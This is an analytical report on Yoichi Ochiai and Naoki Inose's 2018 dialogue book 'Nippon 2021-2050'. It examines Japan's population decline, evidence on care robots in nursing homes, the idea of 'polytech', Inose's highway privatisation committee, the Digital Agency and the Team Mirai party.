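# "Nippon 2021-2050": Yoichi Ochiai and Naoki Inose's plan for Japan

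## What is the book, and why did these two men write it?

*Nippon 2021-2050* is a short Japanese book about what Japan should do with institutions that no longer suit it. KADOKAWA published it in October 2018. The book is a discussion between Yoichi Ochiai, a media artist and computer scientist who was then 31, and Naoki Inose, a 71-year-old writer on modern Japanese history who had briefly been governor of Tokyo. Its subtitle translates as "general learning and a way of thinking that produce plans from data".

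Ochiai and Inose's *Nippon 2021-2050* (ニッポン2021-2050, 2018) runs to 191 small-format pages in four chapters:

1. Technology solves social problems
2. The Japanese landscape of 2021
3. The power of polytech to change the structure of government
4. The power to form a plan comes from historical understanding

"Polytech" (*poritekku*) is a blend of "politics" and "technology", and means using technical knowledge in making policy and running government. The heading of chapter two uses the phrase *Nihon fukeiron* ("the Japanese landscape"), which is also the title of a Meiji-era bestseller of 1894 by the geographer Shiga Shigetaka. Shiga taught his readers to take patriotic pride in Japan's volcanoes and mists. Inose has spent his career on that period and probably noticed the shared title, though this is a guess.

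The book has one chapter each on technology, landscape, government and history. At 191 pages, it has little room for costed policy. Japanese libraries classify it as social science essays and commentary, which seems about right.

According to the publisher's summary, to solve its mounting social problems and conceive a new era, Japan must look hard at the "modern" that still defines it and update the structures that have stopped working. The publisher presents the book as hints for changing society from two practitioners who both draw up visions and work hard to carry them out. A bookseller's listing, reproduced on JapaneseClass.jp's page on 落合陽一 (Yoichi Ochiai), gives the book's topics as population and industry, the structure of government, and people, and its aim as a vision for Japan after "2021".

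The only parts of the book's text that are publicly available are its title and four chapter headings. These, along with the summary and the sales blurb, are the firm evidence for its contents. The reasoning that connects them has to come from what Ochiai and Inose said and wrote elsewhere. This is weaker evidence, because it shows what each man thought at the time and not necessarily what he put in this book. The distinction matters throughout the rest of this report.

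### Yoichi Ochiai in 2018

Ochiai was born in Tokyo in 1987, the son of the journalist Nobuhiko Ochiai. He studied at the University of Tsukuba and took a doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015. That year he also founded a company, Pixie Dust Technologies, and started a laboratory at Tsukuba. By the time of the book he was an associate professor there and an assistant to the university's president. His field is human-computer interaction, and the author note in the book's library record also lists computer graphics, virtual reality, displays for sight, hearing and touch, digital fabrication and self-driving vehicles. He was a working artist too. His Audible biography lists a World Technology Award in 2015 and an honorary mention at the Prix Ars Electronica, a media-art prize, in 2016.

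But Ochiai became a public figure through his commentary. From 2017 he hosted a weekly discussion programme on the business news service NewsPicks. In January 2018 the publisher Gentosha released his *Nihon Saiko Senryaku* (日本再興戦略, "a strategy for Japan's revival", 2018), which sold very well. Within six months Fujitsu Journal's *【落合陽一×富士通】「均質化された自分」から脱皮せよ* (2018), a report of a talk he gave at a Fujitsu event, called the book a big hit and made a pun on its title. About 1,400 people attended the talk, the most popular of some 120 sessions.

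*Nippon 2021-2050* was one of at least six books that Ochiai wrote or co-wrote in 2018. The others include a guide to the jobs of the next decade, written with the entrepreneur Takafumi Horie, and a textbook on lifelong learning, published in November. Ochiai probably reused material across so many books, so his other work from that year is a fair guide to his half of the conversation with Inose. It is hard to know, though, which of his ideas he discussed with Inose and which he saved for other books.

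Ochiai returns most often to the idea of **digital nature**, his name for a world in which computing is so widespread that nobody can cleanly separate the artificial from the natural. In his doctoral thesis, "Graphics by Computational Acoustic Fields", software shapes a field of sound waves in the air, which holds up small particles and moves them to form images. There is no screen, and a spectator would struggle to say where the computer ends. *Digital Nature*, his book of June 2018, extends the idea to whole surroundings. He argues there that a sufficiently advanced mass of computers cannot be told apart from nature, and he expects the change to reach the economy and democratic politics, with variety replacing standardisation. After the dialogue with Inose, he took up the theme again in an online lecture in March 2021, "The digital becoming nature". The lecture was part of a seminar held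 by 夢洲新産業・都市創造機構 (2021), a body promoting new industry on the Osaka island of Yumeshima, in the run-up to the 2025 World Expo.

Digital nature is a loose forecast. It has no date or threshold, and it is hard to say what observation would count against it. It works better as an explanation of why Ochiai approaches social problems as he does. If computing will be part of the environment anyway, then a village bus or a hearing difficulty is already a design problem. None of the four chapter headings contains the phrase, so it is unclear how much the dialogue relies on it.

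### Naoki Inose in 2018

Inose was born in Nagano prefecture in 1946, graduated from Shinshu University, and did graduate work in political science at Meiji University. He made his name in the 1980s with books on how modern Japan took shape. They covered the making of the emperor's public image, the myths about land ownership, and the government's decision in 1941 to start a war that its own analysts had forecast Japan would lose. The book on the 1941 decision bears most directly on the claim about data. He also wrote biographies of the novelists Yukio Mishima and Osamu Dazai.

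He then went into government, serving under Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi on the commission that examined Japan's public highway corporations, whose privatisation he had long demanded. In June 2007 the governor of Tokyo, Shintaro Ishihara, made him a vice-governor. When Ishihara resigned in the autumn of 2012, Inose became acting governor, and that December voters elected him governor with the most votes in Tokyo's history.

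In November 2013 it emerged that Inose had taken 50 million yen in cash from Tokushukai, a hospital group, shortly before the election. He called it a personal loan, which he had since repaid. The loan was interest-free and unsecured, and he had kept the money in a safe deposit box and not reported it. He changed his account during four days of questioning in the metropolitan assembly, and senior politicians pressed him to resign. He left office on 24 December, after 372 days. In his resignation speech he called himself an amateur at politics.

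At the time of the dialogue, Inose had been out of office for nearly five years and was again earning his living as a writer. Since July 2022 he has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, as a member of the Japan Innovation Party.

The summary's line about practitioners who sweat is sales copy, but it does suggest why a publisher would pair these two. Inose had worked inside the state and fought parts of it, while Ochiai built devices and ran a company. They had also come to the same worry separately. Inose published a book in 2005 on how a country might prosper at zero growth, and another in 2007, when Ochiai was just leaving school, subtitled "a growth strategy for a society of declining population". Ochiai's revival strategy came out nine months before the dialogue. On this evidence, the most likely motive is that each already had a diagnosis of Japan but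 lacked something the other had. Inose had the history and the experience of office, and Ochiai had the engineering and a large young audience.

### Why the title starts at 2021

In 2018, much of Japan's planning extended only to 2020, because Tokyo was to host the Summer Olympics that July. Inose had played a leading part in winning the Games. He chaired the bid and went to the 2012 London Games to launch it, but put it at risk in April 2013 by making disparaging remarks about Istanbul and the Muslim world, which he had to apologise for. The International Olympic Committee chose Tokyo in September 2013, and Inose resigned as the city's governor three months later.

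The title begins in 2021, the year after the Tokyo Games were due to be held. By then the building boom would be over, the visitors would have gone home, and the country would have to face problems that the Games had let it put off. The bookseller's listing puts "2021" in quotation marks, which suggests that the date is symbolic.

Ochiai and Inose had picked 2021 as the first year after the Tokyo Olympics, but in March 2020 the organisers postponed the Games because of the pandemic. The Games opened in July 2021, with Tokyo under a state of emergency. It would be unfair to hold this against the two men, since nobody in 2018 was planning for a postponement, and their argument about institutions doesn't depend on when the Games were held. It does show how little a book of this kind can rely on a precise start date.

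The other end of the range is further off than most politicians care to look. Ochiai turns 63 in 2050. Inose would turn 104.

### The argument, and what "the modern" means in it

The key word in the publisher's summary is *kindai* (近代), and "modern" is a slightly misleading translation. In English, "modern" usually means up-to-date, but *kindai* is a historian's term for the period that began with the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to turn a patchwork of feudal domains into an industrial state. Within about twenty years it had replaced the domains with prefectures under Tokyo's control, set up a national school system, and introduced conscription, a cabinet and a constitution. Japanese has a separate word for the present day, *gendai*, so a Japanese author can complain without contradiction that the country is still stuck in *kindai*. Ochiai did so more than once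 in 2018, when he also co-wrote *Datsu Kindai Sengen*, roughly "a declaration of leaving the modern behind".

In the dialogue, *kindai* covers the institutions and habits that Japan has built since the Meiji era and that still shape the country. The central claim about them is made in steps, and the talk reported by Fujitsu Journal, given a few months before the book came out, provides reasoning for several of those steps.

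Japan's institutions were made for a growing, industrialising country. Ochiai told his audience that mass media and modern schooling had probably worked more effectively in Japan than in any other state. He argued that if a government assumes its population will keep rising, it is efficient to make people uniform, because a varied population is harder to lead. So everyone got the same lessons and the same news. He did not call this a mistake, and it worked while the economy was expanding.

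The conditions those institutions were made for no longer exist. Ochiai, drawing on his experience as a member of a Cabinet Office project committee, said that bureaucracies want to design the ecosystem of the past because they use past methods for what comes next. He accepted that this was proper behaviour for a bureaucracy, but thought it would fail because the policies now needed have no precedent.

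Meanwhile the country has changed. Ochiai gave the example of a village of several hundred people that shrinks to one old man. No one is going to cut him off from the roads and pipes built for hundreds, so somebody has to find a new way to pay for them, perhaps by selling electricity. A solution that suits this village will not suit the capital, and Ochiai concluded that centralised rule has to give way to a more independent and dispersed system. Policy, economic planning, education and infrastructure would all have to change together.

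The last step in Ochiai and Inose's argument is that new plans must start from data and from knowledge of how existing institutions arose. The evidence for this step is in the book's subtitle and the heading of chapter four. In the subtitle, data is the raw material, and *kyoyo* (a broad education in history, the arts and science) and a way of thinking turn it into a *koso*, a large and coherent plan. The chapter heading names history as the source of *kosoryoku*, the power to form such plans.

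The book's argument is weakest where it claims continuity between the Meiji era and today. After 1945 the American-led occupation gave Japan a new constitution, a new school system and elected governors, so much of what the Meiji state built had formally gone by 1950. The economist Yukio Noguchi has argued that much of the post-war economic system dates from wartime controls of around 1940, and owes less to the nineteenth century than people suppose. Ochiai and Inose could plausibly reply that deeper habits, such as central direction and uniform schooling, survived both the wartime controls and the occupation. The remedy depends on which origin is right. A government could repeal wartime controls one at a time, but that would not end a 150-year-old habit of looking to Tokyo for instructions.

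Figures on present use can show that a village school is nearly empty, but not whether it was also a polling place, an earthquake shelter or the reason young families stayed. Someone who knows why the state put the school there will ask about those things before closing it. This is the best answer Ochiai and Inose could give to an engineer who accepts their account of decline but doubts that history has much to do with the cure, and who might prefer to measure the country as it stands in 2018 and design for that.

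## Can technology make up for a shrinking population?

Plans for Japan in 2050 usually rely on the **medium projection**, the official population forecast based on middle assumptions about births and deaths. Demographers at the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research publish new forecasts roughly every five years. In 2017, in the forecast that Ochiai and Inose would have known, they projected a population of about 101.9 million in 2050, assuming that women would go on having around 1.44 children each. (A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady without migration.) In 2023 they lowered that assumption to 1.36 but raised their 2050 figure to about 104.7 million.

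Migration explains most of the rise. The 2017 forecast assumed a net inflow of about 69,000 foreigners a year, while the 2023 forecast assumed about 164,000. The later forecast therefore has fewer Japanese babies and many more foreign workers, which a planner would miss by looking only at the total.

The latest count looks much worse, but it covers only Japanese nationals, while the official projections also include foreign residents. In August 2026, *日本の人口減少めぐり* (J-CAST News, 2026) reported 119,736,483 nationals, about 920,000 fewer than a year before. It was the seventeenth fall in a row and the largest so far, and it took the figure below 120 million for the first time in 42 years. The reported fall matches the resident register for January 2025, which listed 120,653,227 nationals, or 916,744 more than the new count. Japan also had about 3.7 million foreign residents in 2025.

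A fall of 916,744 is about 0.76%. If the number of nationals kept falling at that rate for the 24 years from January 2026 to January 2050, about 83.3% of them would remain (0.9924^24 ≈ 0.833), or about 99.7 million.

The actual number of nationals will probably be lower, because the rate of loss is still rising. The large post-war generations are reaching the ages at which most people die, and each new group of potential mothers is smaller than the last. Immigration offsets part of the loss. In *人口減少下での100年後の日本を考える*, the economist Tomoya Mori notes that the number of nationals fell by 860,000 in 2023 but the number of residents fell by only 600,000, so growth in the foreign population offset nearly a third of the loss. Mori doubts that this can last, since forecasters expect fertility to drop below replacement in all but six countries by 2100. He also notes that Japan's own fertility rate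 had already fallen to 1.20 in 2023, well below the long-run rate assumed in the official forecast.

### Cities and regions after 2021

The second chapter's heading, "The Japanese landscape of 2021", suggests a survey of places, but it is unclear which ones Ochiai and Inose discussed. They were joining a debate that began in 2014, when a panel under Hiroya Masuda, a former internal affairs minister, listed 896 municipalities, about half the country's total, as at risk of disappearing. The panel counted a municipality as at risk if its number of women aged 20 to 39 was expected to halve by 2040. In November 2026, Yam News (2026) reported in *日本地方創生迎人口轉折* that Masuda said regional policy should not be a fighting retreat and that private companies must lead the way to new industries. According to the same report, the number of households will peak in 2030 and the number of 18-year-olds will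 fall below a million around 2035.

In the Fujitsu talk, Ochiai proposed loosening central control and letting each place find its own solution. Mori, by contrast, uses a low-fertility scenario in *人口減少と地方消滅* (2026) and concludes that the decline of regional cities and the concentration of people around Tokyo are unavoidable.

Mori's forecasts depend on two changes, the fall in population and the falling cost of transport and communication. His reasoning about the second counts against the hope that technology will save Japan's villages. Distance protects a small city's shops, clinics and offices from competitors in the capital while travel and communication are expensive, but once they get cheap, a Tokyo firm can serve the same customers from Tokyo. Cheap communication also lets a designer or a doctor work from a village, as Ochiai could reply. But Tokyo has kept growing relative to the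 rest of the country through half a century of bullet trains, mobile phones and then the internet, so it is up to the optimists to show why further advances would reverse the trend.

### Decline as an opportunity

Ochiai thinks a shrinking population can be good news, and he set out his reasoning in *Nihon Saiko Senryaku*. In January 2019, three months after the dialogue, he published *Nihon Shinkaron* ("a theory of Japan's evolution"), which JapaneseClass.jp lists with a subtitle that describes population decline as a historically rare chance.

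"Nippon 2021-2050" argues that Japan can automate sooner and with less trouble than other countries because it is running out of workers. When machines take over work in a country with plenty of workers, people lose their jobs and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machinery in the 1810s. In Japan, machines would fill posts for which nobody applied, so there would be much less to fight about. Other countries will age later, and Japan can sell them whatever it has worked out by then.

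Very little of this argument is visible in the dialogue. Ochiai and Inose titled their first chapter "Technology solves social problems", which states the conclusion but not the reasoning. The headings, summary and listing don't include the points about resistance or exports. Ochiai published the argument both before and after the dialogue, so he probably raised it with Inose, but this is an inference.

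Others have independently reached the same view. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called Japan's ageing a technological opportunity for global leadership, partly because of the country's acute labour shortages and favourable politics. The philosopher Kohei Saito is much gloomier. In the television discussion that J-CAST News covered, he called Japan's situation the limit of capitalism, citing the shrinking workforce, the rising cost of social security, the decline of the regions and the failure of every policy to raise the birth rate.

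Inose had come to the subject through an older case of depopulation. His 2007 book on growth in a declining population is about Ninomiya Kinjiro, an early nineteenth-century farmer whom a feudal lord hired to revive villages that had lost much of their population. Ninomiya's methods were mostly financial and involved no new machines. He capped what households and the lord could spend, and lent out the surplus to get land back into use. His work suggests that a shrinking community can recover a long way through better budgeting, so it would have been a good case to put to Ochiai. No published account of the dialogue records whether Inose did so.

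"Nippon 2021-2050" probably doesn't discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence in any depth. Its headings, summary and listing never mention AI, and the first heading puts technology among the solutions. These suggest that Ochiai and Inose treat AI only as a tool for social problems, though the book's 191 pages may include a passing remark about risk. Ochiai had already written more about AI in a 2017 book, also listed on JapaneseClass.jp, on survival strategies for an age of "super-AI". It has a 34-item list for people preparing for a "singularity" in the 2040s, when machines would surpass their makers. The title suggests that he was interested in how a person gets by in such a world.

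### A wheelchair without a pusher

Elderly care is a natural test of the argument because demand for it rises as the workforce shrinks. Ochiai had already worked in this field as part of the team that built the Telewheelchair. In its entry for the James Dyson Award, the team complained that an ordinary wheelchair still needed a person standing behind it, as it had for more than a century. The team wanted a chair that would need less human labour. A caregiver wearing a headset steers the Telewheelchair remotely, while software detects people in the way and stops the chair before it hits them.

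The Digital Nature Group (2017), Ochiai's laboratory at Tsukuba, showed the chair at two graphics conferences in 2017 and published a longer paper in 2018. In a user study, the researchers timed people on set tasks with four versions of the system. The chair was still a prototype, and according to *Telewheelchair* (2017), a presenter stayed near it throughout the public demonstration, ready to make an emergency stop. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that moving one chair required both a driver and a presenter.

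Even a perfect version would save little labour beyond the walking unless one caregiver could move several chairs at once. *Discussion of Intelligent Electric Wheelchairs for Caregivers and Care Recipients* (2019) addresses this problem. A workshop identified caregivers' physical fitness and the psychology of older passengers as the main difficulties. The researchers then built a function that lets several chairs operate together, demonstrated it at a nursing home and asked the older people there what they thought. Their feedback is useful to a designer, but it doesn't measure how many hours of work the chairs would save.

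### What robots did in nursing homes

Much better evidence comes from a study by economists of robots already in use. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a national survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes from 2017, the year before the dialogue. About 26% of the homes had robots, most of them mundane devices. Nearly 15% had monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident falls or gets out of bed, about 8% had aids for lifting people, and under 3% had robots for conversation and comfort.

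Comparing care homes with and without robots is weak evidence of the robots' effects, because the homes that buy them are larger and more likely to have a personnel manager. The economists therefore used differences in prefectures' subsidies as an instrumental variable. From 2015 some prefectures subsidised care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), while others had not yet started. The number of robots that a prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 ranged from none to just over one per home. Prefectures with and without subsidies were otherwise much alike, so if homes in prefectures that subsidised more robots had both more robots and different staffing, the robots were probably the cause of the difference in staffing.

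By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28%, of nurses by 39% and of all staff by about 26%. Managers were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. All of the increase was in "non-regular" staff, who have flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. Non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home.

These effects are startlingly large. A plain comparison of the same homes shows only 3 to 8% more staff. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that this comparison hides the benefit because homes that struggle to hire are the ones that turn to robots. That is plausible, but it is hard to see how a bed sensor could double a part-time workforce, and the true effect may well be smaller. The survey also counted workers rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would count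 as having grown. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, the Stanford announcement of the study's publication in August 2026, says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the causal effect. The paper is more careful and calls for further work on causes. In a 2021 version of the paper, Eggleston and colleagues also found that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses, which they attributed to a lighter workload.

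Three of the same economists followed this up with their own survey of homes between 2020 and 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) again found that homes with robots had more staff and better retention, most clearly with monitoring systems. Care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and residents had fewer pressure sores and were restrained less. Homes with robots that help residents move about also had more falls, which the economists connect with frail people trying to become more mobile on unfamiliar equipment. These findings are all correlations, because this study does not use differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect.

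The anthropologist James Wright was much less optimistic. For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he spent months in a Japanese nursing home watching staff try out three machines: a lifting device called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper. He concluded that the robots tended to add work. The staff soon gave up on Hug because wheeling it from room to room took longer than lifting residents by hand. Pepper could lead an exercise class only if a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements for the residents. Paro needed supervision, partly because one resident grew so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

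Wright studied one home and the surveys covered 857, but Wright could see what a care worker did all day, which the surveys could not show. Eggleston and colleagues themselves cite studies in which robots created new jobs for staff, such as fixing faults and managing encounters between robot and resident. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies looked at different machines. Two of Wright's three were for company and entertainment, a type that hardly any home in the 2017 survey had bought, while the success stories are mostly about sensors. Buyers also seem to have concluded that sensors are more useful than companion robots. The columnist 鞠川阳子, in *日本养老照护体系的结构性断裂正在显形* (2026), writes that subsidies now go to lifting aids and sensors and that the fashion for cute companions has passed.

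Managers may also see more benefit in robots than their staff do. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 72% of managers agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. When the government asked workers who had used such robots, 42% said the robots reduced their psychological burden. The questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

### Does the argument hold?

Survey evidence supports Ochiai's point about resistance fairly well. *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026) reproduces the summary of a survey in which 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 chose between two hypothetical nursing homes. The homes were identical except that one used robots and sensors for a large share of one kind of care. About 65% chose the home with robots, and on average people would pay 8% more for it. They were most keen on robots for help with moving about and least keen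 on them for communication. These answers may not predict what respondents will want at 85, since few people know that at 60.

But a shortage of workers removes only one reason to resist technology, the fear of losing a job. Kasagi, the least populous town in western Japan, has 1,007 people and no hospital that admits inpatients, so technology should be especially useful there. Yet when the mayor gave every household a tablet, nearly everyone opposed it, according to the headline of マエノメリ (2026), *入院できる病院もない《廃墟の残る､人口1007人の町》で全戸にタブレット配布*.

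Scarce labour also encourages automation in care less than it would need to for Ochiai's argument to hold. Normally a shortage pushes up wages, and high wages make machines worth buying. But the government fixes the price of publicly insured care, and in 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage. A home in this system also can't charge the extra 8% for its robots, which helps explain why the state had to pay half the cost of each machine.

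The larger difficulty is that the machines seem to save too little labour. Official forecasters expect Japan to need about 2.72 million care workers by 2040 and to be at least 570,000 short, or 21%. The columnist estimates that good lifting equipment saves five minutes per transfer, which in a home of 50 residents equals the work of one or two full-time staff. Homes like those in the 2017 survey have about one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, so a home of that size employs around 42 and would save 2 to 5% of their labour. Counting part-timers as fractions would raise that figure somewhat, and sensors would add to it, but it is still far below 21%. If robots mainly help a home attract and keep staff, as the economists' results suggest, some of those workers may simply have come from other homes nearby.

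Exports are the most speculative part. Participants in a discussion published by the Japan Economic Foundation imagined selling technology that keeps older people in work to China and Europe, and thought the industry might one day rival the car industry. Japan does have a lead, since few other countries have adopted care robots widely. Ochiai continued this theme in his 2021 book on ageing, *落合陽一34歳、「老い」と向き合う*, whose library summary calls Japan a country that meets problems ahead of others. But a bed sensor is easy to copy, and China and South Korea make their own robots. The lead may also be short, since a foundation linked to the South Korean government expects a serious shortage of care workers in South Korea by 2028, ten years after the dialogue came out.

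## How would the book change government?

Officials set the fees a Japanese care home can charge, and prefectures decide whether to subsidise its robots. Much of what technology can do for Japan therefore depends on how the state makes decisions. Ochiai and Inose discuss this in their third chapter, "The power of polytech to change the structure of government".

It is unclear who coined "polytech". In July 2018, three months before the dialogue came out, Ochiai and Shinjiro Koizumi, a politician from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), held a live-streamed discussion of social security with "PoliTech" in its title. Ochiai later based *Nihon Shinkaron* on that discussion. As prime minister, Koizumi's father, Junichiro, had brought Inose into government in 2002.

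### What polytech asks for

The word covers three separate claims:

- Officials should decide on better data.
- The state should automate its services.
- People with technical knowledge should share in making policy.

A government could make any one of these changes without the others. It could put every form online and still let lobbyists decide where roads are built. The chapter heading refers to the structure of government, so Ochiai and Inose presumably wanted broader changes than online forms.

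Ochiai and Inose's other statements suggest roughly how polytech would work. A ministry would publish the figures behind a policy and the assumptions that produced them so that outsiders could check both. Fujitsu Journal reported that Ochiai expected the gap between cities and regions to widen, so the figures would have to be local. Politicians would then choose the aim and ask what current technology makes possible before renewing last year's programme. Engineers would join while the policy was still undecided, because once parliament has passed a law, they can only build what it prescribes.

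Ochiai soon had a chance to try this. In April 2019 he sat on a Cabinet Office panel on ambitious long-term research, alongside a science-fiction writer, an artist and the head of Sony's computer science laboratory, according to the panel's minutes (2019). But such panels only advise, and Inose had learned on a much more contentious one that advice can have little effect.

### Inose's case against the bureaucracy

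Inose's view of government starts from a distrust of official numbers. In *Nihonkoku no Kenkyu* ("a study of the country of Japan", 1997), he investigated the public corporations, which carried out state projects largely with borrowed money. Much of that money came from post office deposits, so ordinary savers were financing projects they had never heard of.

Inose explained his theory of reform to foreign journalists in July 2002, a month after joining the highway committee. "Any reform can be implemented if people share more accurate and objective data", he told them, meaning data better than what the authorities first release. His main example, reported in The Japan Times' *Follow the truth and not bureaucrats* (2002), was the transport ministry's forecast that demand for transport would keep growing until 2030, even though forecasters expected the population to peak in 2006. Inose accused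 the ministry of deliberately publishing its forecast to protect road building, and compared this to the government's suppression of the 1941 forecast of defeat.

The two dates could both be right, since a shrinking population can drive more if more women and older people hold licences. Still, the 24-year gap needed explaining, and the committee later concluded that parts of the ministry's forecast were unsound.

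### The highway corporations

Four public corporations ran Japan's toll expressways, and by 2002 they owed about 40 trillion yen, or more than 300,000 yen for every person in the country. They pooled their tolls, so drivers on busy roads paid for little-used ones. The transport ministry (2002) listed criticisms in its briefing for the committee, including that extending the repayment period from 30 years to 50 had removed any limit on building. The corporations built roads on the government's orders, and no manager was accountable for a road that lost money.

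Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi wanted to privatise them. His office named a committee of seven: the honorary chairman of a business federation, the chairman of a railway company, two professors, a consultant, a journalist and Inose (Kantei, 2002). Influential LDP politicians had publicly asked Koizumi to leave Inose out.

The committee met 35 times, mostly in public, and hired a credit research firm to investigate the companies that depended on the corporations for business. Its written opinion, *意見書* (2002), reports that some 2,500 retired employees of the largest corporation, Japan Highway, were working at 700 outside firms. The four corporations employed about 11,500 people directly, and their satellite firms employed at least 47,000 more. Firms that got under 10% of their sales from the corporations employed an average of 1.7 corporation retirees, while firms that got 70% or more employed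 an average of 6.9.

The committee took this as proof that firms got contracts from the corporations in return for hiring their retirees. It was probably right, since these firms also had a near-monopoly on maintenance work, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A firm that does only highway work has good reason to hire highway staff, and the investigators had picked firms they already suspected of close ties.

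The Japan Times' *Highways amid the shambles* (2002) describes officials, road-related firms and the "road tribe" of pro-construction politicians as firmly opposed to privatisation. Inose received death threats, according to Institutional Investor's *Japan's weary road warrior*. Takashi Imai, the committee's chairman, whose steel company was a major supplier to highway builders, walked out and resigned when Inose insisted on a vote. In October 2003 the transport minister sacked Japan Highway's president, Haruho Fujii, whom he suspected of hiding accounts that showed the corporation was insolvent. Fujii denied the accusations and sued.

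Local politicians also wanted their roads built. Tokyo's governor, Shintaro Ishihara, who later made Inose his deputy, favoured privatisation. But according to a ministry summary of his remarks (2002), he told the committee that Tokyo would take back the money it had put in if the committee stopped the capital's ring roads. The opposition politician Katsuya Okada, in *自己目的化した民営化論議*, complained that even governors known as reformers opposed cuts to the building plan. In his own prefecture, every member of parliament except him had become an adviser to a campaign for a new expressway.

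### From the committee's plan to the government's

Five of the seven members, including Inose, backed the opinion in December 2002. The government did not act on it for nearly a year, then agreed with the ruling parties on a scheme that differed on the main points, as The Japan Times' *Expressway plans get green light* (2003) explains.

| | Committee, December 2002 | Government, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
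| Final owner of the roads | The new companies, after about ten years | National and local governments, after 45 years |
| Use of tolls | Repaying debt; no diversion into new building | Repaying debt, and also security for loans to build more |
| Decision to build | Each company, according to its finances | The minister proposes; a company can refuse if an advisory council accepts its reasons |
| Debt for a new road | Stays with the company that built it | Passes to a state agency once the road is finished |

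The last row matters most because a company that has to repay what it borrows will avoid building roads that few people use. If it can hand over the debt along with the finished road, it has little reason to care how many people use it, and banks will lend freely because the state backs the loan. Two members resigned in protest. Inose stayed and supported the scheme, citing the toll cuts, the break-up of the corporations and a large reduction in building costs.

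The corporations became six companies in October 2005, with a separate agency to hold the roads and the debt. The transport ministry (2006) said the arrangement respected the companies' independence and ensured the debt would be repaid within 45 years. The Japan Times Weekly's *Maze of perpetual highway debt* (2004) had already questioned whether the arrangement would serve the purpose of privatisation if the government kept firm control. The state and a few local governments still own all the shares.

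Inose's most persistent critic was the journalist Yoshiko Sakurai. In *猪瀬直樹氏の“大反論”に反論する* (2008) she argued that companies with no debts, few assets and a ban on profit could not behave like businesses. In 2006 a government council had approved building all of the planned 9,342-kilometre network except for a little over 100 kilometres, which it paused. Inose called the pause a breakthrough, but Sakurai found that the budget tables already included the cost of two paused stretches. She was right about those stretches, and the government restarted work on them in 2012.

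Inose replied that people should judge the reform by money, not distance, and that it had halved spending on new roads to 10.5 trillion yen. He overstated the saving, because his total leaves out 3 trillion yen that Japan Highway was to spend itself. With that included, the 2003 scheme cut the cost of the unfinished roads from 20 trillion yen to 13.5 trillion, or by about a third. That saving of 6.5 trillion yen is still a large one for a committee of seven to have helped achieve.

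Genron NPO, a Tokyo think tank, gave the reform high marks for form, because the laws had passed on time, but low marks for substance. It doubted that the agency could repay the debt within 45 years, by 2050. Parliament has since extended the tolls, first to 2065 and then to as late as 2115, mainly to pay for repairs to ageing roads.

Better data helped Inose discredit the ministry's forecast, expose the satellite firms and make the old system hard to defend in public. But Koizumi left the drafting of the law to the same ministry, which Inose had accused of misleading people. He also needed the votes of a party full of politicians who supported road building. More accurate traffic figures could not change what they wanted, because even an empty road brought construction jobs to their districts.

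High office didn't solve the problem either. As governor, Inose wanted to merge Tokyo's two subway networks. He had a wall between their platforms at Kudanshita station removed, but the merger was no closer when he resigned.

### The Digital Agency

The Japanese government came closest to adopting polytech in September 2021, when it opened the Digital Agency. The pandemic probably influenced this decision much more than any book did. In 2020 the government offered every resident 100,000 yen, and the online application system worked so badly that some city offices asked people to apply by post.

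The agency's first minister, Takuya Hirai, shared Inose's suspicion of official channels. In a 2019 article that the Cabinet Office republished, Hirai, then IT minister, wrote that information passing through ministries may be filtered and biased, so he preferred to question people in the field himself. About a third of the agency's roughly 600 original staff came from the private sector, which brought far more engineers into government than any advisory panel.

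The Digital Agency's record on automation is mixed. By mid-2024 it had removed more than a thousand rules that required people to submit documents on floppy disks and similar media. It also asked about 1,700 municipalities to move their main computer systems to common standards by March 2026. Many missed the deadline, and many reported higher running costs, although the government had promised savings of 30%. In 2025 the agency gave its own staff a generative AI system called Gennai, for tasks such as drafting and searching legal texts, and planned to extend it to other ministries in 2026. These uses speed up office work but leave the structure of government largely unchanged.

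Progress on data seems slower. *I went to G7 Digital Ministers Meeting* (Nakamura, 2025) reports that Ichita Yamamoto, a former IT minister and by then a prefectural governor, was still worried about delays in opening up data when the G7 ministers met in 2023. Inose had asked for much the same openness about 21 years earlier.

### Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, has taken polytech into elections. In 2024, aged 33, he ran for Inose's old job as governor of Tokyo without a party or funding (Schneier and Sanders, *Rewiring Democracy Now*, 2026). He came fifth of 56 candidates. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, recalled in a conversation archived on SayIt that the winner, Yuriko Koike, then brought him in to advise the city on "broad listening", the use of software to collect and sort large numbers of citizens' opinions.

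Anno's party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), won nearly four million votes and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house election of February 2026. Its AI interviewer explains a policy to a voter, asks about the voter's experience and challenges the answers. The voter can then see how far the party agrees and whether it adopts the voter's suggestion. *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026), a sympathetic essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions for its 2026 manifesto.

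Voters had spent about 8,000 hours with the interviewer since 2025. That is about seven seconds for each of the party's four million votes, so a small, self-selected group must have done nearly all the talking. People who choose to debate tax with a chatbot are unlikely to resemble the rest of the country, especially the elderly villagers Ochiai worries about.

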